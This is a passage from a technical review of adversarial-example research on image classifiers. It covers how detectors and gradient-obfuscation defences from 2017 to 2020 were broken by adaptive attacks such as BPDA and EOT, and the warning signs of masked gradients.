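Carlini and Wagner also recommend testing on more than MNIST, since the results for border pixels and density scores both disappeared on CIFAR-10. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so they rebuilt them and may not have matched the originals exactly. This limitation matters most where the rebuilt detector did badly against the unaware attacker, as with Metzen and colleagues' detector, which was difficult to train.

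### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) explained why claims about detectors deserve suspicion. He proved that anyone with a robust detector for a budget of ε can build an equally robust classifier for ε/2, without more training data.

Robust detection here means that the system accepts the original image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. The new classifier handles an altered image x̂, within ε/2 of x, as follows:

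1. Run the detector system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return that image's label.

There is always an image for the search to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the system accepts it, its label is correct. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

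The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so the result can't be used to build a practical classifier, but it helps check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power, so even a slow classifier with record robustness would be surprising. He acknowledges that this argument rests on current evidence, since nobody has proved that extra computation can't help.

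He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. Three of the 12 come from papers that Carlini and Wagner had examined:

| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
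| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |

None of the 14 papers claimed such a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

### Detectors since 2017

Later attacks improved on the way Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks. Many evaluations added the detector's score, weighted by λ, to the classifier's loss. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues found in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) that this can waste the perturbation budget, because the search keeps lowering a detector score that is already low enough while the classifier still labels the image correctly. The function G avoids some of this waste because the detector stops affecting the loss once it accepts the image.

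Each step of the attack targets only one network, the classifier until the label is wrong and the detector after that. The attack also removes the part of the step that would affect the other network. Suppose the direction that makes progress against the classifier is (1, 0) and the one for the detector is (−0.8, 0.6). A full step against the classifier would reduce progress against the detector by 0.8. Removing the part along the detector's direction leaves (0.36, 0.48), which makes progress of 0.36 against the classifier and, to first order, has no effect on the detector.

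Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack and a simpler version without the removal on four detectors published between 2019 and 2021. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates of 2 to 13 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.01. With the detection threshold set for 5 percent false positives, the better of the two attacks succeeded 83 to 100 percent of the time. At a budget of 8/255, it succeeded every time against all four detectors.

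Recent detectors still do much worse against attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that measures abrupt changes between a network's layers. On CIFAR-10, it ranked adversarial images above clean ones 96 to 99.99 percent of the time under FGSM, AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks) and the Square Attack, none of which accounted for the detector. When PGD added the detector's score to its loss in a weighted sum, the system resisted only 21 to 23 percent of attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 5 percent false-positive rate. The system resisted 34 percent of attacks using the method of Bryniarski and colleagues, so the weighted sum is sometimes the stronger attack.

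Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, the same detector resisted 93 percent of attacks on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Tramèr's check makes this figure look doubtful. If the classifier's clean accuracy were 90 percent, the result would imply a robust accuracy of about 79 percent at 4/255, after subtracting the 5 percent of clean images rejected. That would match the accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr cited, using a network with only about 1.7 million weights. Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried.

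Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four older kinds of detection score directly, and 97 to 100 percent of the adversarial examples evaded them. Their own detector is a second classifier that checks the first one's answer. They trained it on examples that target both networks, much as Metzen and colleagues proposed in 2017. On CIFAR-10, 57 percent of PGD examples still evaded the detector, compared with almost all of them without this training. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 22 percent.

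A CW-style L2 attack evaded the same detector 96 percent of the time. The detector was trained only on L∞ changes, but the L2 attack could also make larger changes. Its budget was 3.0, whereas changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7. On STL-10, which has larger images, the attack evaded the detector only 38 percent of the time, perhaps because the same budget allows less change per pixel.

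Tests on sets of images have improved more. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test checks whether two sets come from the same distribution by comparing the similarity of images within and between them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced its failure on CIFAR-10 and blamed the way earlier researchers had measured similarity. They compared features from a late layer of the classifier instead of raw pixels, and tuned the measure to separate the two sets. They also changed how the test estimates the differences expected by chance, because adversarial images made from the same photograph aren't independent. The revised test reliably detected adversarial sets, including ones made to evade it. However, the test is retuned on part of each new set, so their attack could target only a version with fixed settings.

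The revised test needs large sets of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that, at a budget of 4/255, the revised test detected 83 percent of adversarial sets of 50 images but only 29 percent of sets of 10. Their own test also measures how spread out the features are and how they respond to random noise. With sets of 10 images, it detected every set made with ordinary PGD and 82 percent of those made by an attacker who targeted the test. With sets of 20, it detected nearly all of both kinds.

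A test of this kind shows only that a set of images is unusual, so someone still has to find the adversarial ones. Harmless changes in the data can also trigger it. It works less well when few of the images are adversarial. When 40 of 50 images were clean, Zhou and colleagues' test flagged the set 35 percent of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

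## Nine defences of 2018 and the problem of unusable gradients

By early 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences with iterative attacks such as PGD and CW, and many defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven of the nine relied on making gradients unusable to an attack. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

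The nine were the conference's defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One was a measure for spotting adversarial examples, which its inventors had not proposed as a defence. Athalye and colleagues kept to the budget in each original paper, because an attack that made larger changes would not refute that paper's claims. Their attacker knew the weights, the defence and the distribution of any randomness, but not the particular random draw. They used PGD for L∞ budgets and CW for L2, with 100 to 10,000 steps as needed.

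The original evaluations were serious efforts and took up about half the length of most papers. Athalye and colleagues said in their conference talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that they had first reproduced the original claims with the original attacks, and had shown their results to the defences' authors.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking caused by a defence's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as the L∞-trained MNIST model did under L2 attack.

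Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, though numerical errors can have the same effect. Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be misleading for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.5 per pass shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, while a factor of 1.5 makes it about 10¹⁷ times larger.

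### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Many of these defences put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule,

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of g's derivatives. The second factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, which works well. The trouble is in J, which may be zero, undefined or useless.

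Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real g forwards and uses the derivatives of a smooth substitute backwards. A step that only cleans an image should leave it nearly the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest substitute is therefore the identity function, whose derivative matrix is the identity matrix. J then drops out:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

Inside PGD, each step works like this:

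1. Run the current image xₜ through the real defence to get u = g(xₜ).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at u.
3. Move xₜ, not u, by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project xₜ back into the budget and the valid pixel range.

In a CW attack, the gradient of the distance term stays exact, and only the gradient of the margin loss uses the substitute.

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, the loss is 3u, where u is the rounded value, and the classifier errs once u passes 0.54. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5. Rounding is flat there, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD never changes the pixel. BPDA gives a gradient of 3. With a step of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, and then to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and causes an error.

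The same example shows why the forward pass must use the real defence. A CW attack on the bare classifier would stop just above 0.54, and the defence would round that back to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against the PixelDefend defence and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

The substitute can be any smooth function that resembles the troublesome layer, which can be anywhere in the network. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

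### Expectation over Transformation

A randomised defence applies a transformation t to the image, drawn afresh each time. An attacker who can't predict the draw can still raise the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample of k draws gives an estimate:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k sampled transformations. PGD uses the sign of this average to take a step, then draws k new transformations for the next step. A CW attack averages its margin loss in the same way, much as Carlini and Wagner did against the dropout detector in 2017.

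If raising one pixel increases the loss in 60 percent of draws and reduces it by the same amount in the rest, a single draw gives the wrong sign 40 percent of the time. The average of 11 draws is wrong about 25 percent of the time, and the average of 101 draws about 2 percent. Taking many PGD steps with one draw each also averages out some of the noise, but a one-step attack lacks this benefit.

EOT estimates the gradient at one point only. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues examined defences whose loss is so rugged that even an accurate gradient at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding area. They averaged gradients over nearby images as well. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 58.6 to 37.6 percent for one randomised defence, and from 48.2 to 30.7 percent for a non-random defence that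 uses a discontinuous function inside the network.

### Reparameterisation

When g is a long optimisation loop, an attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through it. The method is to write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that g leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The loop has disappeared from the right-hand side. The attacker searches over z, and the gradient passes through h once. In a CW attack, where x is the original image, the problem becomes

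minimise ‖h(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(h(z))

where ℓ is the loss that rewards a wrong label. The penalty form suits this change of variable, because projecting z so that h(z) stays inside a PGD budget is harder than clipping pixels. The CW attack already uses a simpler version of the idea, since its tanh substitution produces only valid pixel values.

### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow had blamed adversarial examples on networks behaving too much like linear models. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, tried to break that linearity by changing how the network receives its input. With ten levels, a pixel value x becomes ten digits, and the kth digit is 1 if x is greater than k/10. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The digits stay the same if the value rises to 0.69, but the seventh becomes 1 if it rises to 0.71.

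Ordinary PGD can't work on such a code, so Buckman and colleagues built their own iterative attack and used it for adversarial training. They reported 79.16 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack they knew, compared with a previous best of 50 percent.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with a ramp:

kth ramp = min( max( x − k/10, 0 ), 1 )

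At 0.66 the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0. The pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients for the six digits that are on. Rounding every ramp up recovers the true code. (The paper says to round down, but that would turn every digit into 0.)

Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept 50 percent accuracy against the defence's own attack at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. BPDA reduced its accuracy to zero, and to 1 percent at half that budget. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80 percent figure using the original attack, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 30 percent. They measured 47 percent for adversarial training on ordinary pixels, so the encoding made the network less robust. They attribute this to training only against the original attack, which produces weaker adversarial examples than BPDA.

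The original paper contained a hint of this. Adversarial examples transferred from a standard adversarially trained network lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack left it at about 80 percent.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, defended ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. Their defence resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible results. They expected a small shift to spoil iterative attacks, because these fit their changes so closely to one network and one alignment.

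Some of their evidence supported this. In one test they allowed only four positions, one pixel apart, and ran CW on three of them. The classifier, Inception-v3, still labelled 70.2 percent of the images correctly at the fourth position.

Xie and colleagues' strongest test required the attacker to fool the classifier on 21 fixed patterns at once. CW reduced the classifier's average accuracy on those patterns to 0.6 percent, but its accuracy on fresh random patterns was 62.9 percent. FGSM with a budget of 10/255 did the most damage on fresh patterns, reducing accuracy to 32.8 percent. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and added that it might never converge.

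EOT only needs to draw a few new patterns at each step, not go through them all. Because the patterns are new each time, the search can't settle on a change that works only for a fixed set. For the same reason, a model trained on fresh data generalises better than one that has memorised 21 examples. With EOT and a budget of 0.031, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier give the chosen wrong label every time, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier in all ten random draws.

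The same defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, had come second of 107 entries in a public contest in 2017. Every entry faced the same pool of 156 attacks, which is useful for ranking entries but doesn't test any of them against an adaptive attack.

### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a generative model to clean images before classifying them. The model, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from those before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in that order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels of the original, on the 0-to-255 scale. PixelCNN tends to assign adversarial examples low probability, so the cleaning should move them back towards ordinary images. With a plain CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence kept 46 percent accuracy under the strongest attack at a budget of 8. With a classifier trained on FGSM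 examples, a version that left probable images alone kept 70 percent.

Song and colleagues considered an attack on the whole system and gave three reasons to think it would be difficult. When they tried differentiating through the cleaning process, the gradients vanished, and the attack took about ten hours on 100 images and returned them unchanged. They had also found that gradient descent was poor at finding images to which PixelCNN assigns high probability. Finally, because the classifier and PixelCNN were trained separately, a change that fools one would rarely fool the other. They released their code and invited attacks.

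BPDA avoided the first two obstacles. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step only in the forward pass, took the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applied it to the uncleaned one. Accuracy fell to 9 percent at a budget of 0.031. The third argument may explain part of the remaining 9 percent, but the effect it describes gave little protection. PixelDefend also added no robustness to a classifier that had been adversarially trained with PGD.

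The case for both PixelDefend and random resizing had rested partly on how much computation an attack would take. Athalye and colleagues reject such arguments, at least for attacks of up to several thousand steps, because making an attack ten times slower doesn't make a model more robust.

### The other six defences

The table lists the remaining defences, with accuracy under attack in percent. Budgets are 0.031 in L∞ on CIFAR-10 unless stated.

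| Defence | Gradient problem | What the re-test used | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (ImageNet, L2) | Shattered and stochastic | BPDA and EOT | Over 60 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | High-confidence examples | – | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | EOT | – | 0 |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST, L2) | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 96 | 55 (partial break) |
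| Cascade adversarial training (ε = 0.015) | None | Iterative attack | 16 | 15 |
| Adversarial training | None | PGD | 46 | 47 |

The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from small patches of clean images. The defence's designers thought it particularly important that the attacker couldn't know the random choices in advance. Some of the transformations were both random and non-differentiable, so the attack averaged BPDA gradients over many random draws.

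Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spread out, measured inside the network. If rᵢ is the distance to the ith of k neighbours, the score is

LID = −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a score of about 1.4. Neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, which are almost equally far away, give about 19. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had high scores. The method's inventors added the score to a CW attack as a penalty, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that the penalty's gradient pointed towards the current neighbours, which change as the image moves. They instead built high-confidence adversarial examples without regard to the detector, and these passed as normal 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for clean images.

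### Defense-GAN and the second attempt

Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, the defence uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to the image, then classifies G(z). Its inventors had attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much the image could be changed, CW fooled the weakest version only 30 percent of the time.

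Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterisation with h = G to look for adversarial images that the generator itself can produce. They found one every time, at a mean L2 distance about 1.4 times that for an undefended classifier. These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which would leave them unchanged. The real defence often resisted them because its imperfect search returned slightly different images, which the classifier labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it with BPDA and succeeded 45 percent of the time.

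In the talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues offered Defense-GAN as an open challenge. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues met it in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They searched over z with the margin loss, averaged over random noise added to G(z), so that the resulting image would stay adversarial when the defence moved it a little. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell from 55 to 3 percent at the same budget, and to 5 percent with the settings its inventors had recommended.

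That budget was large. The papers divide the L2 distance by the number of pixels, so the limit of 0.0051 is an ordinary L2 distance of about 4.0. Attacks on the undefended classifier needed only 1.45 on average. The 3 percent figure refutes the claimed robustness at the 0.0051 limit, but it gives little idea of how Defense-GAN would do at a smaller distance.

### A correction and a reply

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes a defence that switches off neurons at random while the network runs and scales up the outputs of the rest. In each layer, it draws neurons with probability proportional to the size of their output and keeps any neuron drawn at least once. For example, if two neurons have outputs of 3 and 1 and the defence makes two draws, it keeps the first with probability 0.94 and the second with probability 0.44. Dividing the outputs of the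 kept neurons by these probabilities leaves each neuron's average output unchanged.

The re-test reported zero accuracy, but it had tested the wrong version of the defence. Guneet Dhillon, the defence's lead author, and Carlini, who had written the faulty code, corrected this in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The original method averages the network's output over many random runs, but Carlini had left out the averaging. To keep clean accuracy at about 83 percent, he had to draw twice as many neurons as the original paper prescribed, which Dhillon and Carlini say should have alerted him.

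Against the correct version, the published EOT attack produced the chosen label less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps. Examples built on the undefended network succeeded 70 percent of the time, which suggested masked gradients. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, with pruning in the forward pass but not the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent. This supported the original conclusion that the defence was ineffective, although the first attack had not been valid evidence for it. They found the error only because both teams had released their code.

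Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, designed defences against BPDA and EOT. They argued that BPDA depends on g(x) ≈ x and that EOT needs a differentiable transformation, so their defences distort the image heavily and at random, and include a non-differentiable step. They reported attack success below 7 percent after 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT combined.

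The premises are too narrow, though. BPDA worked against thermometer codes, which look nothing like the original pixels, because the attacker chose a ramp instead of the identity as the substitute. Averaged BPDA gradients also defeated the input transformations, which mixed randomness with non-differentiable steps. Qiu and colleagues invited adaptive attacks on their method. Until someone tries other substitutes, the 7 percent figure mainly measures how well one substitute works.

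### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training changes a network's weights without adding a preprocessing step. The resulting classifier has no rounding, randomness or loop, so backpropagation gives its exact gradient and attacks on it did not need BPDA or EOT. Exact gradients can still fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples, but Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masked gradients.

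The claim was also modest, and it rested on much the same attack that the re-test used. Several of the broken defences had claimed far more, based on attacks that couldn't use their gradients. The claim for cascade adversarial training was similarly modest. This method trains a network partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier one, and its paper reported 16 percent accuracy under a strong CW attack. The defence survived the re-test, but it is very weak, since ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70 percent accuracy at the same budget.

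### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masked gradients, because a properly working attack should not produce them.

| Result | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Many steps can search more thoroughly than one, so the longer search is probably stuck | Random resizing: 32.8% accuracy under FGSM, 62.9% under CW |
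| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the other does, and more | Thermometer encoding: 67% under transfer, 80% under direct attack |
| An attack with no budget still fails on some images | It could replace the image with one from another class | Defense-GAN: fooled at most 30% of the time |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing, even with 100,000 guesses | – |
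| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | It allows every change that the smaller budget did | An adversarially trained ImageNet network: accuracy rose from 84% to 90% as FGSM's budget grew from 2 to 10 |

In the tests by Xie and colleagues, FGSM and CW were not equally constrained. FGSM used its full L∞ budget, while CW searched for the smallest L2 change and stopped near the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the image can undo the attack. The last example, from the same paper, is a network without random resizing that was adversarially trained against one-step attacks. These include FGSM, so the training may explain the rise.

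An attack that needs no backpropagation gives a further check. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses one called SPSA. It nudges all the pixels in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. In the rounding example, nudging the pixel at 0.52 by 0.05 each way gives rounded values of 0.6 and 0.5 and losses of 1.8 and 1.5. The estimated slope is 0.3/0.1 = 3, although the true gradient is zero. The size of the nudge matters, because a nudge of 0.01 would not change the rounded value or the loss.

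Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. Most of the signs come from comparing two attacks, and if both attacks fail for the same reason, the comparison looks normal.

The signs are still useful when they appear. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence with a reported accuracy of over 60 percent on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image grey, so no ten-class model can do better than about 10 percent. The defence also scored higher under attack (94 percent) than without one (83 percent).

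The cause was BPDA, which the test code had applied to a step where it didn't belong. Removing it, a one-line change, brought accuracy down to zero. The defenders then added a component that included a rounding step, and this time they left BPDA out where the attack needed it. Carlini put it in and broke the defence again. Dhillon and Carlini had warned in 2020 that BPDA follows a gradient that is wrong by design, and that in many cases an attack does worse with it than without it.

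## Thirteen defences of 2020, and whether tailored attacks can be automated

The re-tests of 2017 and 2018 changed how researchers evaluated their own defences. Almost none ran an adaptive attack on a new defence in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the newer claims were more reliable. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and evaded every one. They write that almost all the original researchers had tried an adaptive attack, although their case-by-case accounts indicate that this was not done for at least three defences. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

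Breaking the defences of 2018 had required a new technique, BPDA. Existing tools were enough to break the thirteen defences of 2020, and the original evaluations had failed because of how people used those tools.

### How to build an adaptive attack

Most papers that break a defence present only the final attack. Tramèr and colleagues also described their failed attempts, and they worked in roughly the same way each time:

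1. Read the paper and the code, and guess why the original attacks failed. Odd results help, such as an attack that still fails with an enormous budget.
2. Write the simplest loss that matches what the attacker needs to achieve.
3. Maximise it, usually with PGD, using enough steps for the loss to settle. If the gradients are poor, try a method that doesn't need them.
4. Where the attack fails, look at the logits, the loss and each part of the defence separately. Revise the guess and repeat.

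They made an attack more complicated only when a simpler one had failed, because a simple attack can fail for fewer reasons. Their attacks ended up simpler than the ones in the original papers.

They also wanted the loss to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a better attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a search that finds the highest value may return an image that doesn't fool the defence. This is a different problem from the one seen with defensive distillation, where the loss can be too flat for an attack to climb.

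### A loss that rewarded the wrong thing

Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class. Each detector scores how much an image looks like a genuine member of its class, and is trained to give low scores to altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the defence rejects the image if that label's detector scores it below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand attack.

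The defence's designers had attacked it in two stages. They used the margin loss until the classifier made an error, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. But the defence checks only the detector for the predicted label. Suppose the correct class is A, the classifier predicts B, and the threshold is 0. If B's detector scores −2 and C's scores 1, the attack keeps raising C's score while the defence keeps rejecting the image because of B's.

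Another version has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack again raised the highest wrong score, without regard to the correct one. If A is the correct class and the scores for A, B and C go from 5, 2 and 1 to 9, 6 and 5, the loss, which is B's score, rises from 2 to 6, but the label is still A.

For the first version, Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class t and maximised

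zₜ − (highest other logit), until this passes a small constant κ, and then hₜ

where hₜ is the score from the target's detector. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. For the second version they used the same method with detector scores in place of logits. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and a 5 percent false-positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent for the first version and from 55 to 37 percent for the second.

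These figures are probably close to the true values. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and nothing in the design suggests masked gradients. But 37 percent is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the training method is responsible, because it never trained the correct class's detector to stay confident on altered images.

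### Randomness that the attack didn't average out

ME-Net deletes pixels at random, then reconstructs the image with matrix estimation, a family of methods for filling in a grid of numbers from some of its entries. Its designers ran PGD with BPDA, substituting the identity function for the whole process. They restarted the attack several times, but this didn't make the gradients less noisy, because each step still used a single random choice of pixels.

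Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original result, in which the standard model had 35 percent accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 50 percent. They then used EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random choices at each step, which cuts the noise by a factor of about six. Accuracy fell to 15 and 32 percent, respectively. The same network design keeps over 40 percent with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained model less robust, as thermometer encoding did in 2018.

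They also investigated why the standard model still kept 15 percent accuracy. The identity function was a poor substitute for the reconstruction, which barely filled the gaps and returned roughly the image with pixels missing. Yet a more accurate gradient, which took the missing pixels into account, did slightly worse. When they attacked the network without any preprocessing, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10 percent. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network a little robust, so a better attack on the full defence would probably lower accuracy by only a few more points.

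### PGD with too few steps

The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. It has no rounding or randomness, so ordinary PGD should work. The original paper reported 48 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01.

Its PGD runs had ten steps of ε/10 each, so a pixel could move by ε in total. From the unaltered image, that is just enough to reach the limit. From a random start, a pixel near one limit may need to move almost 2ε to reach the other, which takes 20 steps. This may explain an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the original results: the basic iterative method, which starts from the unaltered image, tended to beat PGD. They improved the attack in stages:

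| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7 |
| Brendel and Bethge attack added | 5 |
| The same attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0 |

Like the Boundary Attack, the Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a distant image that the model already misclassifies and works inwards. PGD alone had removed 41 of the 48 points.

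### The other ten defences

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, unless otherwise stated. A dash means Tramèr and colleagues gave no comparable figure.

| Defence | Original result | Re-test | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All: keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 13.1, or 50.0 with adversarial training | 0, or 0.16 | Averaged the slope over 20,000 nearby points |
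| The Odds are Odd: rejects images whose logits shift under noise | Caught 71.4% of attacks | Caught none | Copied the logits of a clean image, with EOT |
| Generative classifier: scores how well each class explains the image | – | 0 | Copied the internal features of another class |
| Sparse Fourier transform: compresses the image first (MNIST, L0) | Over 75 with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels to fool it | Ran CW through the compression step |
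| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy: a new training loss | 24 | Under 0.5 | Used the defence's own distances as the loss |
| Error-correcting codes: networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57 | Under 5 | Removed unstable arithmetic, used the margin loss |
| EMPIR: a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5 at ε = 0.1 | 1.5 at ε = 0.031 | Ran PGD on the average of the networks |
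| Temporal dependency: compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | – | Always evaded | Fooled both transcripts at once |
| Mixup inference: blends the image with random others | 57 | 43.9 | Took gradients through the blending |
| Turning a weakness into a strength: rejects images that are unstable, or too far from a boundary | – | 0 | Searched between the original and a confident adversarial example |

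Some of these defences added almost no robustness. Attacking the Sparse Fourier defence required changing no more pixels than attacking an undefended model, for which Carlini and Wagner had reported 15. The mixup model's accuracy was 42.5 percent without the blending, so the defence added at most 1.4 points. With the speech defence, the median of the largest change to the audio rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

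### Common faults in the use of PGD and CW

Several papers stopped their attacks too early. The k-Winners-Take-All paper ran 20 to 40 steps without restarts on a network whose loss jumps when the image changes slightly. It also used the L2 version of CW but measured robustness in the L∞ norm. An attack that minimises the wrong distance should do much worse than one aimed at the right norm, but in the paper's results the two were often within a few points of each other. This suggests the L∞ attacks were weak.

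Running more attacks doesn't help if they are nearly the same. The ensemble diversity paper listed the basic iterative method, PGD and a version with momentum. All three follow the gradient of the same loss, so when one fails the others probably will too.

PGD and CW also leave recognisable traces, which can make a detector look better than it is. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples tend to be overconfident. CW stops just past the boundary, so a little noise can restore the original label. The Odds are Odd looks for logits that shift under noise. Suppose the predicted class leads a rival by 8 logits on a clean image and by 7 after noise, a shift of 1. A PGD example might go from 30 to 10, and a CW example from 0.1 to −5. The detector catches both, but an attacker can aim for a lead of 8 that noise barely changes. Adding EOT to PGD, as the original paper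 did, makes the wrong label more stable but leaves the lead suspiciously large. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed the image to match the logits of a clean image from another class, and applied EOT to that objective.

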